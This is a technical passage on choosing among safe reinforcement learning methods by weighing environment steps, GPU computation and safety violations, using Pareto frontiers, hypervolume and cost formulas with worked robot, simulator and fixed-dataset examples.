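Suppose the full method reaches the standard after 200,000 steps and 10 GPU-hours, and the plain version after 400,000 steps and 4 GPU-hours. In an ordinary ablation, the model would appear to save 200,000 steps. If the plain version with extra updates reaches the standard after 250,000 steps and 10 GPU-hours, the model accounts for only 50,000 of the steps saved.

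The third and fourth agents need their own tuning. With the second agent's settings, they could learn more slowly than they should, which would make the added model look better than it is. Researchers need to measure safety as well as reward, since extra updates may improve only one.

Recent safe-learning experiments include parts of this test. The PIGDreamer ablations remove or replace parts of the method, but they don't show what SafeDreamer could do with 28% more computation. Lim and Yoo came closer by matching the number of steps per update, which ruled out larger batches as the reason that 8,000 simulations worked better than 2,000. In an earlier test, in 2024, Wu and colleagues gave other methods as many updates as CAL. This showed that extra updates alone don't explain CAL's safety, but it didn't match total computation, because CAL also trains several cost critics.

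## Choosing a method when the expenses differ

Even a fair comparison often has no outright winner, because the method that needs the least data may need the most computation. In the made-up example below, all four agents reach the same reward and final level of safety. The plain and world-model agents have the same figures as in the matched comparisons above.

| Agent | Environment steps | GPU-hours | Unsafe steps in training |
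|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 20,000 |
| Several critics | 400,000 | 15 | 8,000 |
| World model | 200,000 | 11.1 | 6,000 |
| World model with safety filter | 300,000 | 30 | 300 |

### The Pareto frontier

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The world model dominates the agent with several critics, so the designer can discard that agent without knowing how to weigh data, computation and accidents against each other. None of the remaining three methods dominates another, so together they form the Pareto frontier. If the agents earned different rewards, reward would be a fourth measure.

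Each added measure makes it harder to discard a method. If the rankings of eight methods on different measures were unrelated, an average of 2.7 methods would remain with two measures and 5.8 with four. Ramanujam and colleagues compared eight algorithms on reward and violations alone, and one to five remained, depending on the environment. So the designer should leave out measures that don't matter, such as training violations in a simulator.

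The designer can plot environment steps on one axis and computation on the other, then join the frontier points with a stepped line, because diagonal lines would suggest intermediate results that nobody has measured. The designer can also draw a separate chart for each limit on safety violations under consideration.

A method with an adjustable setting can produce a range of trade-offs between reward and safety cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a method with one such setting, which controls how strongly updates favour safety. Plotting reward against safety cost for different values of this setting gave a roughly straight line, and most other methods performed worse than this line. But those methods ran with a safety limit of zero, so the comparison doesn't show what they could achieve with other limits.

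The frontier varies with the random seed. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, recommends drawing one frontier per seed and marking the region that a given share of them reach. If seven of ten seeds meet the standard within 300,000 steps and 1.5 million updates, that point belongs to the 50% region but not the 90% region. Runs that never meet the standard still count toward the total number of seeds. A designer who can do only one training run on a physical robot should use the 90% region.

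Extra seeds help most where the ranking is uncertain. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that a discarded candidate really dominates one on the frontier, and repeating the measurement only if that probability is intermediate.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. The researcher chooses a reference point that is worse than every method on every measure, then calculates the size of the region between it and the frontier. For a single method that needs D steps and C updates, this is

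(D_ref − D) × (C_ref − C).

Hypervolume is useful for comparing two adjustable methods, each with its own curve. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) notes that the true frontier has the largest possible hypervolume, as long as the reference point is worse than every point on it.

However, the ranking can depend on the reference point. In the earlier example of data reuse, an agent needed 500,000 steps and 0.5 million updates at σ = 1, or 200,000 steps and 3.2 million updates at σ = 16. With a reference point of 600,000 steps and 4 million updates, σ = 1 scores higher, at 350 billion to 320 billion. If the reference point is raised to 8 million updates, σ = 16 scores higher, at 1,920 billion to 750 billion. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives a similar example, in which the scores of two sets of solutions change from 44 and 40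 to 48 and 49.

A method outside the region set by the reference point scores zero. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that when methods differ greatly, only the best may score above zero. Zero scores can be useful in safe reinforcement learning, because if the reference point is placed at the safety limit, policies that exceed the limit score zero.

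Hypervolume also doesn't account for what the user needs. In a water-management problem from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), one round of training almost doubled the expected benefit to users but raised hypervolume by only 30%. A designer who has even rough prices should use those instead of hypervolume.

### A combined budget for data and computation

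Rybkin and colleagues add the two expenses together:

F = C + δD.

C is the amount of computation, D is the number of environment steps, and δ is the amount of computation equivalent to one step. Adding C and δD makes sense when computation and steps use up the same resource, such as money or time. If a robot takes 100 milliseconds per step, an update takes 10 milliseconds, and the two never overlap, then δ is 10 updates.

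In the data-reuse example, the agent needed 300,000 steps and 1.2 million updates at σ = 4. With one update as the unit, moving from σ = 1 to σ = 4 pays when

1,200,000 + 300,000δ < 500,000 + 500,000δ,

which simplifies to 700,000 < 200,000δ, or δ > 3.5. Moving from σ = 4 to σ = 16 pays when

3,200,000 + 200,000δ < 1,200,000 + 300,000δ,

or δ > 20. The table gives the total F in millions of updates.

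| Price of a step, δ | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 13.2 |

If σ can take any value, setting the derivative of F to zero gives δ = σ + σ^1.5/2. The best σ is therefore 4 when a step is worth 8 updates (δ = 8) and 16 when it is worth 48.

These thresholds assume that every update takes the same amount of computation. If the batch instead shrinks as σ rises, at the rate assumed in the earlier example, the thresholds fall from 3.5 and 20 to about 0.6 and 2.4 when the designer counts arithmetic operations. They stay close to 3.5 and 20 when the designer counts time, because smaller batches save little time.

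Rybkin and colleagues set δ to approximate running time: 10 billion arithmetic operations per step for the DeepMind suite, 5 billion for OpenAI Gym and 10,000 for Isaac Gym. With the network and batch sizes they used at σ = 1, a step is equivalent to about 0.4 updates on the DeepMind suite and 8 on OpenAI Gym. The DeepMind agents have much larger networks, so each update takes far more computation. On the DeepMind suite, the best σ fell by about 31% each time the total budget doubled, so a larger share of the budget should go to data when the target reward is higher.

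### Adding a price for violations

If V is the number of violations in training and κ is the price of each one, the total becomes

F = C + δD + κV.

Suppose the agent has v violations per step throughout training. Then V = vD, and

F = C + (δ + κv)D.

Violations therefore raise the effective value of saving a step from δ to δ + κv updates. At 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, v is 0.025. If preventing one unsafe step is worth 1,000 updates, κv is 25, which is enough to justify σ = 16 even if δ is zero.

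The simplification fails if heavier reuse changes the violation rate. At 25 violations per 1,000 steps, the agent takes 7,500 unsafe steps in a 300,000-step run at σ = 4 and 5,000 in a 200,000-step run at σ = 16. If the rate at σ = 16 rose to 37.5 per 1,000, the total would again be 7,500, and the shorter run would prevent no violations. The designer should also check when violations happen, because the shorter run prevents few of them if most occur in the first 50,000 steps.

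### Should serious harm have a price?

If harm is given a price, a large enough saving on computation can justify any amount of it. That is reasonable for scratched paint, which the robot's owner can pay to repair, but much harder to defend for injuries, because the people who get hurt are usually not the ones who save the money.

The alternative is to set a ceiling and minimise the other expenses within it:

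minimise C + δD subject to V ≤ V_max.

In a related argument about training objectives, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025, *Position*) recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. One reason they give is accountability. A developer can relax a requirement by lowering a penalty weight, which looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can question.

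Ramirez and colleagues also show that minimizing the total for a fixed δ can't always reproduce the choice a designer would make under limits on steps and updates. Suppose σ = 4 needed 2.9 million updates instead of 1.2 million. It would then never have the lowest total, because σ = 1 has a lower one when δ is below 12 and σ = 16 does when δ is above 3. But if the designer were limited to 350,000 steps and 3 million updates, σ = 4 would be the only setting that fits.

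A fixed penalty rate that works on one task may also fail on another. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPOCost, which subtracts safety cost from reward at a fixed rate. It met the safety limit on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level, but only three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty during training, missed the limit only once across all three levels.

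Assigning each violation a fixed penalty κ assumes that the designer knows κ, that ten violations are ten times as bad as one, and that savings in computation or samples can make up for violations. Setting a limit on violations avoids these assumptions, but the designer has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and at least one method has to stay within the limit. The limit also gives an agent with no violations no advantage over one that barely meets it.

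In the data-reuse example, a ceiling of 6,000 unsafe steps allows at most 240,000 environment steps, which requires σ to be at least 8.2. If violations are the only expense of taking steps, setting κ to about 790 updates would also lead a designer to choose σ = 8.2, so the ceiling implies a value for κ. No value of σ can meet a ceiling below 2,500 unsafe steps, because the agent needs at least 100,000 environment steps however often it reuses them. The designer would then need an agent with a lower violation rate, or a simulator.

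Some measures that look like strict limits on violations still let higher reward make up for them. *SB-TRPO* reports "safe reward", the average reward after setting the reward of every episode with a violation to zero. A policy that earns 100 per episode but has a violation in one episode out of five scores 80, which beats a policy that earns 75 and never has a violation.

A designer can combine the two approaches by putting a price on repairable damage and setting a limit on injuries. Since nobody knows V before training, enforcing the limit means stopping the run when it reaches that limit, even if the agent hasn't finished learning.

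### Training on a physical robot

Suppose a robot and its supervisor cost $40 an hour and a graphics processor costs $3 an hour. The robot takes ten steps a second, so 1,000 steps cost $1.11. It waits during updates, so each hour of computation costs $43. One in 100 unsafe steps causes damage that costs $50 to repair, so κ is $0.50 per unsafe step. The table gives the resulting costs for the three agents on the Pareto frontier, rounded to the nearest $10.

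| Agent | Computation and waiting | Steps | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $120 | $1,110 | $10,000 | $11,230 |
| World model | $480 | $220 | $3,000 | $3,700 |
| World model with safety filter | $1,290 | $330 | $150 | $1,770 |

The filter is worth using here, although it needs more steps and far more computation than the world model alone. It would also be the choice if the limit were ten damaging collisions, because the plain agent has about 200, the world model 60 and the filtered agent 3. A density check like SAVED's can also be worthwhile on a robot, since it takes little computation.

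If repairs were free, the world model would still be cheaper than the plain agent, because it saves $890 worth of steps for $360 of extra computation and waiting. But the filter would no longer save money, since it uses more of everything else.

### Training in a fast simulator

Suppose the agents train in a simulator that runs 300,000 steps a second on the same $3-an-hour processor. Simulating a million steps costs less than a cent, and violations harm nobody. The totals are about $8 for the plain agent, $33 for the world model and $90 for the filtered agent, the reverse of the ranking on the robot.

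The world model takes 8.3 extra GPU-hours and saves 800,000 steps, which is about 0.037 seconds of extra computation per step saved. It therefore saves time overall only if the simulator runs slower than about 27 steps per second. Heavy reuse of data can also fail to justify its extra computation. On CRAX, SAC replayed each step about 16 times on average but did no better overall than PPO, which was faster.

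In a fast simulator, an extra model is worth adding only if it saves computation or improves the final policy. A flow model can save computation by replacing a slow solver. A safety filter can improve the final policy if the robot will still use the filter after training, but the designer should then judge it by how safe the robot is in deployment.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A factory or hospital may have a fixed set of records and allow no experiments. Every method then uses the same D, so δD adds the same amount to each total. Training also causes no new violations, so the choice depends only on computation and how the finished policy behaves.

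Suppose a factory spends $3 on an extra GPU-hour to generate violations for training a safety critic. This reduces faulty batches from 5 in 1,000 to 4, and each faulty batch loses $2,000. The factory saves an average of $2 per batch, which covers the extra computation within two batches. But if the more cautious policy also earns $5 less on every batch, the factory loses a net $3 per batch. Lost reward can therefore matter much more than computation, and FISOR did lose reward when PROCO made it safer.

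The most promising models here help the agent use its records more carefully, for example by estimating density ratios or uncertainty, or by generating examples of violations. In a hospital, where a bad policy could injure patients, the designer should set a limit on harm and reject any policy whose safety they can't establish from the records.

A factory that needs policies for several safety limits can also save computation by training one adjustable policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method, PLS, that adapts one policy to different limits by changing its reward target. PLS does most of its computation during the initial training, whereas methods such as COptiDICE must train a new policy for each limit. But PLS has to test different reward targets in the real environment, so it doesn't suit settings that allow no tests.

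### Training once and acting many times

If training takes T units of computation and each action takes p, the total after n actions is T + np. Method B, which needs more training than method A but less computation per action, has the lower total when

n > (T_B − T_A) / (p_A − p_B).

Suppose a planner trains in 20 GPU-hours and takes 0.05 seconds per action, while a policy network trains in 30 GPU-hours and takes 0.001 seconds per action. The network needs 36,000 more GPU-seconds of training but saves 0.049 seconds per action, so it breaks even after about 735,000 actions. If each deployment lasts 1,000 actions, that is 735 deployments. A fleet of 100 robots would reach that total within eight deployments each.

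The same calculation works for violations. In the driving experiment described earlier, COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events than CAL in training but 113 fewer collisions in 6,000 test runs. If all these events were equally serious, COX-Q's lower collision rate would offset its extra unsafe events in training after about 33,000 runs.

Savings elsewhere can't make up for missing a control deadline. The planner takes 50 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a robot that acts ten times a second but too slow for a drone that acts 50 times a second and has only 20 milliseconds for each decision. The designer should discard methods that are too slow before comparing the expenses of the rest.

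### When prices are uncertain

Designers rarely know these prices exactly, but they often don't need to. In the data-reuse example, σ = 4 is the best of the three settings for any δ between 3.5 and 20. A wrong choice near a threshold also adds little to the total. Choosing σ = 4 instead of σ = 16 raises the total by 6% at δ = 25, but by 34% at δ = 100. On the physical robot, the filtered agent remains the best choice until the price of an unsafe step falls from $0.50 to about $0.16.

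Exact settings may not matter much either. Fu and colleagues found that many combinations of σ and network size performed almost equally well. Batches two to eight times larger than the predicted best size needed less than 20% more data.

If the designer has no idea of the prices, one option is to try many. Ramanujam and colleagues scored each algorithm on the frontier as

α × reward − (1 − α) × violations,

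with 101 values of α from 0 to 1, and looked for the algorithm that won over the widest range. TRPO-Lagrangian was on the frontier in seven of eight environments and won over the widest range in three. But this treats every value of α as equally plausible. They also rescaled reward and violations to run from 0 to 1 in each environment, which can make large differences in violations look small and favour algorithms with high rewards.

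Rough probabilities for the prices are more useful than an even spread. F rises linearly with each price, so the method with the lowest expected total is the one that is best at the average price, which may be far from the most likely price. If δ has a 90% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 200, its average is 24.5, and σ = 16 has the lowest expected total even though σ = 4 would probably turn out better. The same reasoning applies to κ, so a small chance of a very expensive accident can justify a large amount of extra computation.
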